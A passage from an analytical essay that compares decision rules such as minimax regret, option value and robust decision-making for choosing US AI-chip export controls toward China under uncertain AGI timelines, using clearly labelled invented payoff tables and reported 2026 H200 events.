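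If we treat Ege Erdil's forecast as a forecast of AGI and spread its 30% chance between 2029 and 2040 evenly over those years, the chances are roughly 23% for a short timeline, 16% for a medium one and 61% for a long one. The break-even chance of a short timeline is then 32%, so capped sales has the higher expected score, 58.5 points to 54. Someone who shares Dwarkesh Patel's expectation of expert-level AI by 2030 would probably put the chance of a short timeline above 40% and choose full denial.

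Break-even probabilities also reduce how much officials have to agree on. If two officials both give a medium timeline a 30% chance, they only have to agree on whether the chance of a short timeline is above or below 25%, even if they differ on the exact probability or the date of AGI.

Splitting a timeline into two with the same payoffs doesn't affect the minimax regret choice, because repeating a column leaves every policy's largest regret unchanged. The split can change the choice if the analyst instead treats the timelines as equally likely and compares average payoffs. With three timelines, full denial wins with an average of 63 against 58 for capped sales. If the long band becomes two bands, 2036 to 2045 and after 2045, with the same payoffs in each, capped sales overtakes full denial, 58.75 to 57.5. Denœux (2018), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, makes this objection to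 equal weighting with the example of an investor who splits one economic scenario into two according to whether there is life on Mars, and ends up buying a different stock.

### How small changes reverse the answer

Full denial wins under minimax regret by only 5 points, 25 against 30. Two of its payoffs are especially uncertain:

- **On long timelines**, full denial might score 30 instead of 40, if it speeds up China's chip industry more than the table assumes. Its largest regret rises to 35, and capped sales wins. Any payoff below 35 has this effect.
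- **On short timelines**, full denial might score 45 instead of 80, if it wrecks the chance of an agreement with China. Capped sales is then the best policy on short timelines, its largest regret falls to 5, and it wins easily. Any payoff below 75 would be enough.

Expected value also depends on these payoff guesses. With a 30% chance of a medium timeline, the first change raises the break-even chance of a short timeline from 25% to 32.5%. After the second change, full denial has a lower expected value than capped sales however the remaining 70% is divided between the other timelines. An official who leaves out probabilities therefore still needs good estimates of the payoffs.

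The medium timeline has little effect on which policy minimax regret selects. The rule would still select full denial if its payoff in that timeline fell from 70 to 36. This is awkward because defenders of the controls expect them to be most valuable in those years.

Anderson and Zachary show that this is a general feature of the rule. When a decision sets a single quantity, such as a cap on chip sales, at most two scenarios determine the answer under fairly mild conditions. Britain's 2015 electricity report considered 19 scenarios, but the two most extreme alone determined the recommended capacity of 47.8 gigawatts. An expert panel that reviewed the 2021 report was concerned about how extreme the deciding scenarios were. Anderson and Zachary conclude that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities often end up relying on an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

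Some of the fragility comes from considering only three packages. The government could also choose a policy between capped sales and full denial by setting a much lower cap. If a policy halfway between the two had payoffs halfway between theirs, it would score 65, 67.5 and 50, and its largest regret would be only 15. Lowering full denial's long-timeline payoff to 30 would then shift the best policy from 50% to about 42% of the way towards full denial, instead of reversing the choice.

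This also gives the official a way to set a cap, which Sullivan and Feldman's matrix doesn't do. But the payoffs of a policy halfway between two others probably wouldn't be halfway between theirs, since the first chips China buys reduce the American compute advantage far more than later ones do.

Minimax regret can also favor different choices depending on whether decisions are made separately or together. Anderson and Zachary describe two identical projects. For each project, going ahead has a regret of 3 in one scenario, skipping it has a regret of 4 in the other, and regret is otherwise zero. Someone judging each project separately would go ahead with both, because 3 is less than 4. Judged together, only one should go ahead, because the maximum regret is 6 for doing both, 8 for doing neither and 4 for doing one. BIS writes its rules on chips, equipment and remote access at different times,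 so it could make a series of choices that each look sensible but form a package the same method would reject.

### Adding a policy that nobody chooses

Suppose somebody adds a fourth policy to the invented table, no controls at all, with payoffs of 10, 20 and 75. It does very badly unless AGI comes late, in which case it does better than anything else. The regrets become:

| Regrets from the invented payoffs | Short timeline | Medium timeline | Long timeline | Largest regret |
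|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full denial | 0 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Capped sales | 30 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Open sales | 60 | 35 | 10 | 60 |
| No controls | 70 | 50 | 0 | 70 |

Minimax regret now picks capped sales, even though the payoffs for full denial and capped sales haven't changed and the new policy ranks last. Full denial would still beat each of the other three policies in a two-way comparison, but it loses when all four are compared together.

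The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. He argued that a sensible rule should satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that adding an option shouldn't change the choice unless the new option is the one chosen. Savage compares a violation of this condition to a customer who was going to buy chicken, hears that the butcher also has goose, and asks for duck.

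One defence of minimax regret is that regret measures missed opportunities. If the government could drop all controls, and doing so would work well on a long timeline, then full denial and capped sales each give up 10 points more than the official had realized. But full denial is still 30 points better than capped sales on a short timeline and 20 points worse on a long one, and it is hard to see why a third policy should affect the choice between them.

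Savage's own defence is more modest. He doesn't claim that the rule finds the best option, only that it's normal for a committee to switch between two options when a third becomes available, even if this would look absurd in one customer. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might well switch to duck once some members learn that they could have goose. Similarly, officials from different departments might settle on capped sales if dropping the controls became a serious possibility. This makes the rule more plausible as a description of compromise, but it doesn't help an official who wants to know which policy is best.

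The flaw also makes the rule easy to manipulate. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best in at least one scenario, somebody can make it the minimax regret choice by adding another option with suitable numbers. In the invented table, changing how well the "no controls" option would do on a long timeline is enough.

| Invented long-timeline payoff of no controls | Minimax regret choice |
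|---|---|
| Below 70 | Full denial |
| 70 to 120 | Capped sales |
| 120 to 135 | Open sales |
| Above 135 | No controls |

A chip company that wanted open sales could therefore get them by exaggerating the benefits of a more extreme policy. This wouldn't work with a policy that is plainly worse than an existing one. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that an option can't affect the minimax regret choice if another option is better in every scenario. The company would have to argue that dropping all controls would be best in some timeline, and claims about the 2040s are the hardest to check.

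The rule is hard to repair. Anderson and Zachary show that, with at least three options, any method that scores policies by a continuous function of their regrets and also satisfies Chernoff's condition is equivalent to expected value with some set of probabilities. They suggest measuring each policy against the median payoff in each timeline instead of the best one, so that adding an extreme policy affects the result less. On the invented table, this method picks capped sales with or without the fourth policy. But capped sales has the middle payoff in every column of the three-policy table, so the method favours it because of where it ranks among the listed policies.

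Denœux treats Chernoff's condition as a convincing reason to reject minimax regret and reports an alternative from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz. They proved that, under some technical assumptions, a rule that satisfies this condition and three others can depend only on each option's best and worst payoffs. One such rule takes a weighted average of the two, and it picks full denial from the invented table unless the worst payoff gets more than 60% of the weight. But the average doesn't depend on which timelines produce those payoffs, so the rule has the same weakness as maximin when one timeline is better under every policy.

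The practical precaution is to agree on the list of policies before anyone estimates payoffs, and to leave out policies the government wouldn't adopt. People will still argue over whether dropping all controls belongs on that list.

### When ignoring probabilities is justified

Minimax regret picks full denial from the original table even if the official is 98% sure of a long timeline. With the other 2% split evenly, full denial has an expected payoff of about 41, compared with about 60 for capped sales. Savage gave a similar example in 1954, an even-money bet that the internal combustion engine would be obsolete in American cars by 1970. He thought it obvious that people should bet against this, but his version of the rule, which allows random choices, would have them flip a coin to decide whether to take the bet.

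The best case for ignoring probabilities is that sometimes none are worth using. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) discusses situations in which people can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. The economist Frank Knight distinguished this kind of uncertainty from ordinary risk in 1921. Many economists deny that the distinction matters, because people's choices reveal the probabilities they act on. Sunstein answers that the choices of two pet Labradors also reveal probabilities but don't show that the dogs know the odds.

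Critics say such rules require an extreme aversion to uncertainty. Economists raised this objection against the philosopher John Rawls's use of maximin in his theory of justice. They argued that only someone with infinite risk aversion would give up a likely gain of any size to improve the worst case slightly. Sunstein replies that this argument assumes people know which gains are likely. Without any probabilities, he says, they can't make that trade.

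That reply works for what Sunstein calls pure uncertainty, but not for bounded uncertainty, where people know that a probability lies within some range. Sunstein thinks pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, though the essay's possible examples of uncertainty include the chance that AI causes horrific harm within 50 years.

AGI timelines look like a case of bounded uncertainty. The forecasts are unreliable, but METR's measurements and the surveys are still evidence, and an official who puts the chance of a short timeline at 1% or 99% has to explain why that evidence should be discounted. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) describes minimax regret as maximally conservative because it doesn't rule out any probabilities. Using it to choose chip controls therefore ignores the evidence officials have against the extreme probabilities.

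Lim and Park also suggest a useful test. A minimax choice is usually the best choice under one set of probabilities, called the least favourable, and people can ask whether they would be willing to act on those probabilities. If the official can choose policies between full denial and capped sales, with payoffs in between, the least favourable probabilities for the invented table are 40% short, 0% medium and 60% long. It is hard to think of a forecaster who gives no chance to the medium timeline, 2030 to 2035. Lim and Park designed the test for people who have just received new data and may want to abandon their original plan, a problem that also arises when choices are made in stages.

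Savage thought minimax regret was acceptable when the chosen option's largest possible regret was small compared with that of other serious options. An official could then answer any critic by pointing out how little regret the choice risked. In the invented table, full denial risks 25 points of regret and capped sales risks 30, which is too small a difference to support that answer.

Sunstein suggests that a regulator considering maximin weigh how much it would improve the worst case against what it would sacrifice. This rough comparison needs payoffs but no probabilities. Choosing capped sales over full denial raises the worst payoff from 40 to 50 but gives up 30 points if the timeline is short. That counts against maximin here, though a cautious official might still accept the trade if a payoff of 40 meant a disaster and 50 didn't.

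### Keeping a range of probabilities

An official who can't defend a single probability may still be able to defend a range. The official can then calculate each policy's expected regret under every set of probabilities in the range and pick the policy whose highest expected regret is lowest. Statisticians call this rule Gamma-minimax regret. If the range includes every possible set of probabilities, the rule is the same as ordinary minimax regret, and if the range includes only one, the rule is the same as maximizing expected value.

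Suppose the official gives a medium timeline a 30% chance and puts the chance of a short one between 15% and 40%. The expected regret of full denial is highest at 15%, where it is 13.75, and that of capped sales is highest at 40%, where it is 15. The rule therefore narrowly favors full denial, which has the lower maximum. If the range is 10% to 30% instead, the maximum is 15 for full denial and 12.5 for capped sales, so the rule favors capped sales. On this table, the rule favors full denial when the midpoint of the range is above the break-even point of 25%, and capped sales when it is below.

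Even a ranking of the timelines by likelihood can be enough to change the choice. Anderson and Zachary recommend such rankings for planners who don't want to give numbers. An official might say only that a medium timeline is at least as likely as a short one, which caps the chance of a short timeline at 50%. The highest expected regret of capped sales then falls from 30 to 17.5, while that of full denial stays at 25, so capped sales becomes the better choice. If the official adds that the chance of a long timeline is at most 60%, the figure for full denial falls to 15, and full denial becomes the better choice again. Both statements are fairly weak, and many forecasters would accept them.

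Using a range of probabilities doesn't fully answer Chernoff's objection. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives an example in which a player whose probability for an opponent's move lies between 0.25 and 1 changes her ranking of two actions when a third is no longer available. Similarly, with a 15% to 40% chance of a short timeline, adding a no-controls option switches the choice from full denial to capped sales. But the objection matters only when the range includes the break-even point of 25%. If the whole range is above that, full denial has lower expected regret than capped sales at every point in it, so adding another policy can't switch the choice to capped sales.

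The range itself can be arbitrary, and widening it from 15–40% to 5–40% changes the answer to capped sales. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) makes the ends of the range less important by giving each forecast a weight and multiplying its expected regrets by that weight. Suppose an official considers two forecasts, a 15% and a 40% chance of a short timeline. If the second gets four fifths of the weight of the first, the maximum expected regret for capped sales drops from 15 to 12, which is lower than the figure for full denial. The weights are also a matter of judgement, but they let the official count a forecast partially instead of accepting it completely or discarding it.

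A range can also represent a group of people who disagree. Savage considers a group, such as a jury, whose members want the same things but assign different probabilities. Each member works out how far each policy falls short of the one they think best. The group then picks the policy with the smallest maximum shortfall across members.

Suppose one adviser gives the short, medium and long timelines probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and another gives them 5%, 15% and 80%. Under the invented payoffs, the first adviser prefers full denial and expects capped sales to be 17.5 points worse. The second prefers capped sales and expects full denial to be 13.75 points worse. Under minimax regret, the group chooses full denial because its maximum regret is 13.75 points, compared with 17.5 for capped sales.

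The method would still choose full denial if 99 more advisers agreed with the second one, which is why Savage calls it "flagrantly undemocratic". It also rewards advisers who lie about their forecasts. If the second adviser claims to be certain of a long timeline, the shortfall of full denial rises to 25 and the group chooses capped sales. The first adviser can then claim to be certain of a short timeline, which raises the shortfall of capped sales to 30, and the group returns to full denial.

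## Option value and which mistakes can be undone

The decision rules so far treat the choice of chip controls as final. In practice, BIS changes its rules about once a year, and between changes it learns a little more about when AGI might arrive. That is a reason to start with whichever policy is easier to reverse. Economists use the term "option value" for the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known.

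Supporters and opponents of export controls can both appeal to option value. The United States can't take chips back once they are in China, so refusing to sell keeps its choice open. But refusing also pushes Chinese companies towards Chinese chips, and they may not return to American ones when the United States wants to sell again.

### What waiting is worth

Arrow and Fisher developed the idea for decisions about land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Suppose a government can develop a valley now, or leave it alone and decide again in ten years. Development is permanent. The government doesn't yet know how valuable the untouched valley will be, but it will know by the time it decides again.

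If the government develops the valley now, it has to live with that choice however valuable the valley turns out to be. If it waits, it can pick the better use once it knows. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the advantage as

option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

where P and D are the later benefits of preserving and developing the valley, and E is the probability-weighted average. The first term is the average result of choosing after the facts are in. The second is the result of choosing beforehand on the averages alone. The difference can't be negative, and it doesn't depend on any dislike of risk. Analysts often leave it out all the same. Fisher writes that generations of them have done so, Fisher included.

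Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies in their 1994 book on investment. Suppose a hypothetical factory costs $1,000 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 this year, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At a 10% interest rate, the expected revenue from building now is worth $1,100 today, for a profit of $100. If the company waits a year, it can see the new price and build only if the price has risen, for a profit of $650. Since there is a 50% chance of that, waiting is worth $295 today after discounting, nearly three times as much as building now.

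Fisher showed that this model and the one about land are formally equivalent. In both, waiting has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting and can still act on it.

Climate policy is a closer parallel to chip controls than the valley is. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, points out that climate policy involves two irreversible losses, the money a government spends if it acts too early and the warming it allows if it acts too late. Option value therefore doesn't automatically favour waiting. Whether to wait depends on which loss is larger and which is harder to repair.

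### What selling and withholding each make permanent

A seller has little control over chips after delivery. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares chips to generators. A power company can cut off a customer or raise the price, but the maker of a generator can't control what the owner does with the electricity. The January licences include conditions on resale and remote use that are meant to keep some control. Tang and Tran doubt that these conditions will work inside China, where buyers can redirect chips after import and shell companies can hide who is using them.

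The loss of control over exported chips is permanent, but it matters less as the chips age. A chip sold in 2027 could matter a great deal if AGI arrives in 2029 and very little if it arrives in 2040. China's gains from using the chip, such as better models and more experienced engineers, may last longer. Chipmaking equipment loses importance more slowly than chips do, because one machine can make new chips for many years.

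Withholding chips does a different kind of permanent damage, because a Chinese developer who moves to Huawei's chips has to rewrite software, retrain engineers and sign supply contracts, and then has little reason to move back. According to Just Security, the controls have already made Chinese AI companies trust American suppliers less. Beijing has added to the pressure to switch by publicly warning about the security of American chips and setting energy-efficiency rules that discourage the use of some of them. Tang and Tran suggest that controls may shorten the period in which China depends on American chips, and the controls work because of that dependence.

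It is harder to say how much of this damage withholding chips causes, because China might have stopped using American chips anyway. Just Security argues that selling chips wouldn't create lasting dependence. Anthropic began on Nvidia's chips and now does most of its computing on others, and Google DeepMind trains its Gemini models on Google's own chips. If American laboratories could switch without any political pressure, Chinese ones probably can too. If so, withholding chips gives up little that the United States could have kept by selling them.

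The comparison makes switching look easier than it would be for a Chinese company, though. Anthropic and Google DeepMind moved to chips that the world's best factories make in quantity for Amazon and Google. Huawei can't use those factories, and its chips are scarce. As long as they remain scarce, many Chinese companies will want Nvidia's chips, however reliable they think American suppliers are. Withholding chips probably does most of its permanent damage once Chinese factories can make enough to replace them.

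### How China responded to the H200 licences

The January 2026 licences were a rough test of whether China would return to American chips after more than three years of restrictions. At first, Beijing came close to refusing. In the week the new American policy took effect, Chinese customs officials told their agents that H200s were not permitted, and other officials summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. One person briefed on the matter called it "basically a ban for now", according to The Standard's *China's customs agents told Nvidia's H200 chips are not permitted, sources say*. Officials deliberately left "necessary" vague, but said university research laboratories might qualify, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly tightens Nvidia H200 restrictions, limits purchases to special cases* (2026).

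By July, Beijing had softened and planned to let leading companies buy some H200s, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, if they stated how many they wanted and why (The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026)). The chips were for training models, and officials wanted companies to favour Chinese processors for running them. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw this as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" without giving up self-sufficiency. Over the next few months, several large internet companies reportedly received about 10,000 H200s each.

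Approvals then stalled, and in early November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to two anonymous sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Nvidia announced that it was halting H200 supplies to China. Colette Kress gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, AsiaOne reported. Asked about it the next day, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said only that China had already stated its position many times (Yicai's *英伟达停止向中国供应H200芯片，外交部回应* (2026)).

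The figure of 600,000 H200s is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the assumed price of $25,000 each, they would cost $15 billion, more than four times what Nvidia appears to have earned from licensed sales to China this year. Nvidia or its distributors may still own many of them, some may have arrived through other channels, or the sources may be wrong. By IFP's measure, 600,000 H200s have nearly as much processing power as all the AI chips China was expected to make in 2026. If the figure is right, letting them into China would cut the American advantage in that year's new chips from 31-fold to about 16-fold.

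Such a stockpile would also shift the option from Washington to Beijing. Washington can't easily recall chips that have reached Hong Kong, but Beijing can decide when to let them into the mainland. It could keep them out while it builds up demand for Huawei's chips, then admit them if Chinese laboratories fall too far behind.

Chinese companies are still interested in Nvidia's chips despite the government's caution. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the American rules, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

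The controls don't seem to have destroyed demand for American chips, but they have probably made Beijing less willing to let companies buy them. Beijing was already pursuing self-sufficiency before 2022, yet it let Nvidia sell freely then. It later moved within a year from nearly prohibiting purchases to rationing them, apparently because Chinese laboratories needed compute for training. An American offer to sell in 2029 might therefore still find buyers if Chinese chips are scarce, but very few otherwise. In February, Tang and Tran similarly described H200 imports as a temporary bridge while Chinese production grows.

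American policy has been unsteady too. The US government restricted the weaker H20 in 2025, then allowed it again that August in return for 15% of the revenue. Licensed H200 shipments later lasted only a few months. A Chinese company that plans around American chips has to expect the supply to stop again. Each change may be sensible given what officials know at the time, but it gives Chinese buyers less reason to trust the next offer to sell.

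### A two-stage example

The invented payoff table from the discussion of minimax regret can show how the two kinds of damage trade off. Here we drop the medium timeline and assume a 40% chance of a short timeline and a 60% chance of a long one. The official chooses between full denial and open sales, learns which timeline is true, and may then switch.

Switching late is worse than choosing correctly from the start. Let d be the points lost by starting sales late on a long timeline. It can't exceed 25, because a loss of 25 would make late sales no better than permanent denial. Let r be the points that late tightening recovers on a short timeline. It can't exceed 60, the gap between open sales and full denial.

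| Invented payoffs | Short timeline (40%) | Long timeline (60%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full denial throughout | 80 | 40 | 56 |
| Open sales throughout | 20 | 65 | 47 |
| Hold first, sell if the timeline is long | 80 | 65 − d | 71 − 0.6d |
| Sell first, tighten if the timeline is short | 20 + r | 65 | 47 + 0.4r |

If switching policies caused no losses, either flexible plan would be worth 71 points, 15 more than the best fixed policy. Those 15 points are the option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense. In practice, switching causes losses that reduce the option value and can determine which plan is better.

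If waiting loses 10 points and late tightening recovers 20, holding first is worth 65 points and selling first is worth 55. Now suppose waiting loses 22 points, because Chinese companies have almost entirely moved to Huawei by the time the United States is ready to sell, and late tightening recovers 30. Selling first is then worth more, at 59 points to 57.8.

In general, holding first is better when 0.6d + 0.4r is less than 24. Even if waiting loses the full 25 points (d = 25), selling first is better only if late tightening recovers more than 22.5 of the 60 points at stake (r > 22.5). Advocates of selling first therefore have to show both that controls damage trust and that the United States could stop selling in time for it to matter.

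The choice also depends on the chance of a short timeline. With d at 10 and r at 20, holding first is better if that chance is above 20%. With d at 22 and r at 30, the chance has to be above about 42%. Two officials with the same forecast could therefore favor different policies because they disagree about how readily Chinese customers would return after a delay.

How China would act if the United States had never withheld chips has little effect on this comparison. If Beijing would limit imports just as strictly whether sales began now or later, open sales would be worth less than 65 on a long timeline, but both flexible plans would lose the same number of points. Beijing's caution supports selling first only if further delay would make Beijing more cautious. Its response to the licences alone isn't enough to establish that, because nobody knows how it would have responded to the same offer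 a year earlier.

A government could also start with capped sales. Hanemann found in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that some conclusions about option value change when partial development is possible, and the same is true here. In the invented table, capped sales score 50 on a short timeline and 60 on a long one. Suppose that switching from capped sales to the better policy closes the same fraction of the remaining gap as in the cases above.

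| Invented switching costs | Hold first | Capped sales first | Sell first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting costs 10, late tightening recovers 20 | 65 | 61.8 | 55 |
| Waiting costs 22, late tightening recovers 30 | 57.8 | 62.4 | 59 |

Capped sales are the second-best option in the first case and the best in the second. They leave less damage to repair whether AGI arrives early or late, which helps most when repairs are difficult. The assumption of equal fractions favors them, though, because a small volume of sales may do little to keep Chinese customers loyal. The year's H200 trade provides some evidence of this.

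The option value in these cases is also small compared with the uncertainty in the payoffs. In the first case, flexibility adds 9 points to the payoff of the best fixed policy, but plausibly revising our estimate of the payoff from full denial could change it by more than 9 points. The OECD chapter describes a similar result for Costa Rican forests, where option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than valuing the forests properly.

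### Whether the signal would come in time

The example assumes that the official learns the truth early enough to act on it. A government that sells first would have to stop well before AGI arrives, because a new chip rule takes an estimated one to two and a half years to affect new Chinese models. If AGI arrives at the end of 2029, Washington's deadline for stopping sales would fall between mid-2027 and the end of 2028.

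If METR's trend continues, public models would handle two-week software tasks around May 2027. If officials treated that as the signal to act and wrote a rule within six months, the rule would begin to affect Chinese training at the end of 2028 or later. That might be soon enough if AGI arrives in late 2029, but not if it arrives in 2028. Officials would also have to act on a measurement that many forecasters don't accept as evidence that AGI is near.

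Tightening controls late could still stop a large share of chip purchases, because purchases tend to grow over time. For example, if Chinese purchases would double each year from 2027 to 2029 without new controls, a ban at the end of 2027 would stop six sevenths of the three-year total. Many of those chips would have arrived too late to train a model by the end of 2029, but they could have run a great many copies of one.

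Politics could delay the ban. The decision to license the H200 followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and a company with tens of billions of dollars in Chinese orders would have more reason to lobby against a ban. A government that plans to sell first will probably need stronger evidence to stop sales than it needed to start them.

A government that starts by withholding chips has the opposite problem, because no single event will show that AGI is far off. The timeline counts as long only if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2035, so an official who waited for proof would withhold chips for nine more years. By then China may have little use for them, and d would be close to its maximum. To allow sales sooner, the official would have to act on weaker evidence, such as several years of stalled progress on long tasks.

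Suppose the official in the two-stage example holds first, with d at 10, and then follows a signal that is right with probability q whether the timeline is short or long. If the signal wrongly points to a long timeline, the official starts selling and scores only 20 points. If it wrongly points to a short one, the official continues full denial and scores 40. The plan's expected payoff is then 32 + 33q, which is 65 points with a perfect signal and 58.4 with one that is right 80% of the time. If the signal is right less than about 73% of the time, the official would do better to ignore it and keep full denial, which is worth 56.

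If no useful signal comes, both flexible plans become fixed ones. Holding first becomes full denial, worth 56 points, and selling first becomes open sales, worth 47. Full denial scores higher because of the invented payoffs and the 40% chance of a short timeline, not because of option value. If that chance were below 29%, open sales would score higher.

### Building the capacity to act

Governments can find ways to get signals earlier and respond to them faster. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that they should spend heavily on this now while avoiding strict rules for AI developers. The paper assumes that AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, possibly within ten years, and that nobody knows what form the change will take. It also assumes that governments will eventually have to oversee the technology, and that building the capacity to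 do so takes years. A government that waits until the dangers are obvious will probably be too late to respond proportionately.

Their programme includes reporting by frontier developers, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security for model weights and much more competitive hiring. They also favour rules that take effect only when a stated trigger occurs. They would accept nearly any expense, almost all of which would fall on taxpayers. They argue that a measure with only a 5% chance of helping with so large a transition would justify the money.

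Winter and Bullock don't discuss chip controls. They use the term "export controls" once, in an endnote defining dual-use technology. They mention Dario Amodei's proposal for democracies to control the AI supply chain together, but only to argue that allies need secure ways to share information.

Their proposals on information would still help with chip policy. The Biden administration proposed that BIS collect safety and security reports from the developers of the most advanced models. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have sent an email every few months. The government abandoned the plan after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Reports like these could show officials what unreleased models can do before the public finds out. In the two-stage example, earlier knowledge would lower d for a government that holds first and raise r for one that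 sells first, so it would help under either plan.

The advice to avoid heavy regulation for now is harder to transfer to chip exports. It works for American developers because Congress can still regulate them in 2029 even if it did nothing in 2027, but Congress can't regulate a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Refusing to sell chips also closes off possibilities, as Huawei's growing list of customers suggests. Chip policy has no equivalent of building capacity and waiting, because both selling and refusing to sell change what China does next.

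Acquiring an option can provoke a response. China's commerce ministry objected to the November rule on remote access two days before it took effect. The ministry accused Washington of departing from what the two countries' leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Hiring more AI experts costs the government only money, but a new power to cut off China's compute may speed up China's search for alternatives before the United States uses it.

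## Robust decision-making and what a full study would need

Changing one invented payoff often changed which policy came out ahead. A real analysis of chip controls would have at least five uncertain inputs, with too many combinations to work through by hand. In robust decision-making, the analyst uses a computer to test a policy in thousands of possible futures, finds out what the futures in which it does badly have in common, and tries to improve the policy. Several people have proposed using this method for AI policy, but nobody appears to have published a full study that applies it to chip controls.

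### How the method works

Robust decision-making came out of RAND in the early 1990s. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, designed it for deep uncertainty, when the parties to a decision don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Chip controls involve all three kinds of uncertainty, since people disagree about whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, when AGI will arrive and how good an American lead would be.

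An analysis goes through four steps:

1. List the policies, the uncertain facts outside the government's control, the measures of success and the models that connect them.
2. Draw a large sample of combinations of the uncertain facts, and run every policy through each one.
3. Find the conditions that separate the futures where a policy does well from those where it fails.
4. Revise the policy or add a new one to deal with those conditions, then return to step 2.

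The computer has to sample because the number of combinations grows so quickly with the number of inputs. Five inputs with ten possible values each give 100,000 futures, and seventeen such inputs give 100 million billion.

Robust decision-making starts with a policy and searches for the inputs that would make it fail, whereas an analysis based on prediction first settles on the most likely inputs and then finds the best policy for them. People with different forecasts can therefore use the same robust decision-making results. Sullivan and Feldman also avoid a single forecast by using eight worlds, but they had to choose those worlds before knowing which differences mattered most. In robust decision-making, analysts identify the important scenarios from the results of the model runs.

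Models for robust decision-making should produce as wide a range of plausible futures as possible, not accurate predictions. Lempert and colleagues would rather include a few impossible futures than leave out one that matters. If a result depends on a strange future, the analyst can examine that future and throw it out.

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in southern California, used robust decision-making to re-examine a 2005 plan that had ignored climate change. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, report that the plan cost at least 20% more than the original best estimate in about 120 of 200 simulated futures. Costs rose that much only when rainfall dropped, less of it reached the aquifers, and climate change also reduced imported water more than expected.

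The agency could cut the number of expensive futures to about 30 by comparing supply with demand every five years and acting if the gap grew too large. It chose to do this and to expand water recycling and storage for dry years, which brought the number down to 25. Most of the reduction therefore came from the regular reviews. Reviews may help less with chip controls because China, unlike an aquifer, reacts to plans that affect it.

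A plan chosen this way usually still fails in some futures. The 2003 book demonstrates the method on economic growth and the environment. Its best plan set ten-year pollution targets but relaxed them if they became too expensive, and it still did badly in 51 of 2,278 futures. Lempert and colleagues calculated that each of those 51 would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the others for the best alternative plan to be the better choice.

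That sounds like a comfortable margin, but 51 futures with ten times the weight have a combined probability of about 19%:

(51 × 10) ÷ (51 × 10 + 2,227) ≈ 0.19

Someone who puts the chance of those failures at 25% should therefore switch plans. Adding a sudden improvement in technology to the model lowered the required odds to five to one, or a combined probability of about 12%.

### Several meanings of "robust"

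A robust policy does acceptably across a wide range of futures, but "acceptably" needs a definition. Two obvious definitions are that the policy's payoff never falls below a set minimum and that its regret never exceeds a set maximum.

In the invented payoff table, only capped sales score at least 50 on every timeline; full denial scores 40 on a long one. Both policies meet a regret ceiling of 30, since full denial has a maximum regret of 25 and capped sales have one of 30. Capped sales only just pass both tests. No policy would pass if the floor were raised to 51, and only full denial would pass if the regret ceiling were lowered to 29.

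A third definition counts the share of futures in which a policy meets the standard. Suppose full denial's payoff on a long timeline ranges from 20 to 60, with every value equally represented. Full denial then reaches the floor in a quarter of futures. Capped sales always reach it, but only because their payoffs are held fixed. The last two rows also vary capped sales' payoff on a short timeline, from 35 to 65.

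| Invented payoffs that vary | Policy | Meets the floor of 50 | Meets the regret ceiling of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full denial | No | Yes |
| None | Capped sales | Yes | Yes |
| Full denial, long timeline | Full denial | 25% of cases | 62.5% of cases |
| Full denial, long timeline | Capped sales | All cases | All cases |
| Both | Full denial | 25% of cases | 62.5% of cases |
| Both | Capped sales | 50% of cases | 50% of cases |

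When both payoffs vary, capped sales are more robust if the standard is a minimum acceptable payoff, while full denial is more robust if the standard is a maximum acceptable regret. Open sales never meet either standard.

Even the two versions of regret in the 2003 book favor different policies here. Lempert and colleagues also describe relative regret, which divides the shortfall by the best available payoff. They reason that losing $100 matters more when the best option earns $200 than when it earns $1 million. The largest relative regret is 38.5% (25 ÷ 65) for full denial and 37.5% (30 ÷ 80) for capped sales, so capped sales come out slightly ahead. But relative regret makes sense only if the payoff scale has a meaningful zero, as money does. Adding 20 points to every payoff in the invented table would put full denial ahead again.

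Researchers have encountered the same problem with real policies. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, worked out when different definitions of robustness rank options the same way and tested their account on cases in Australia, Italy and the Netherlands. *How robust is a robust policy?* compares five definitions on European energy policy and recommends using several. Giuliani and Castelletti (2016), in *Is robustness really robust?*, suggest treating the definition as one of the uncertain inputs.

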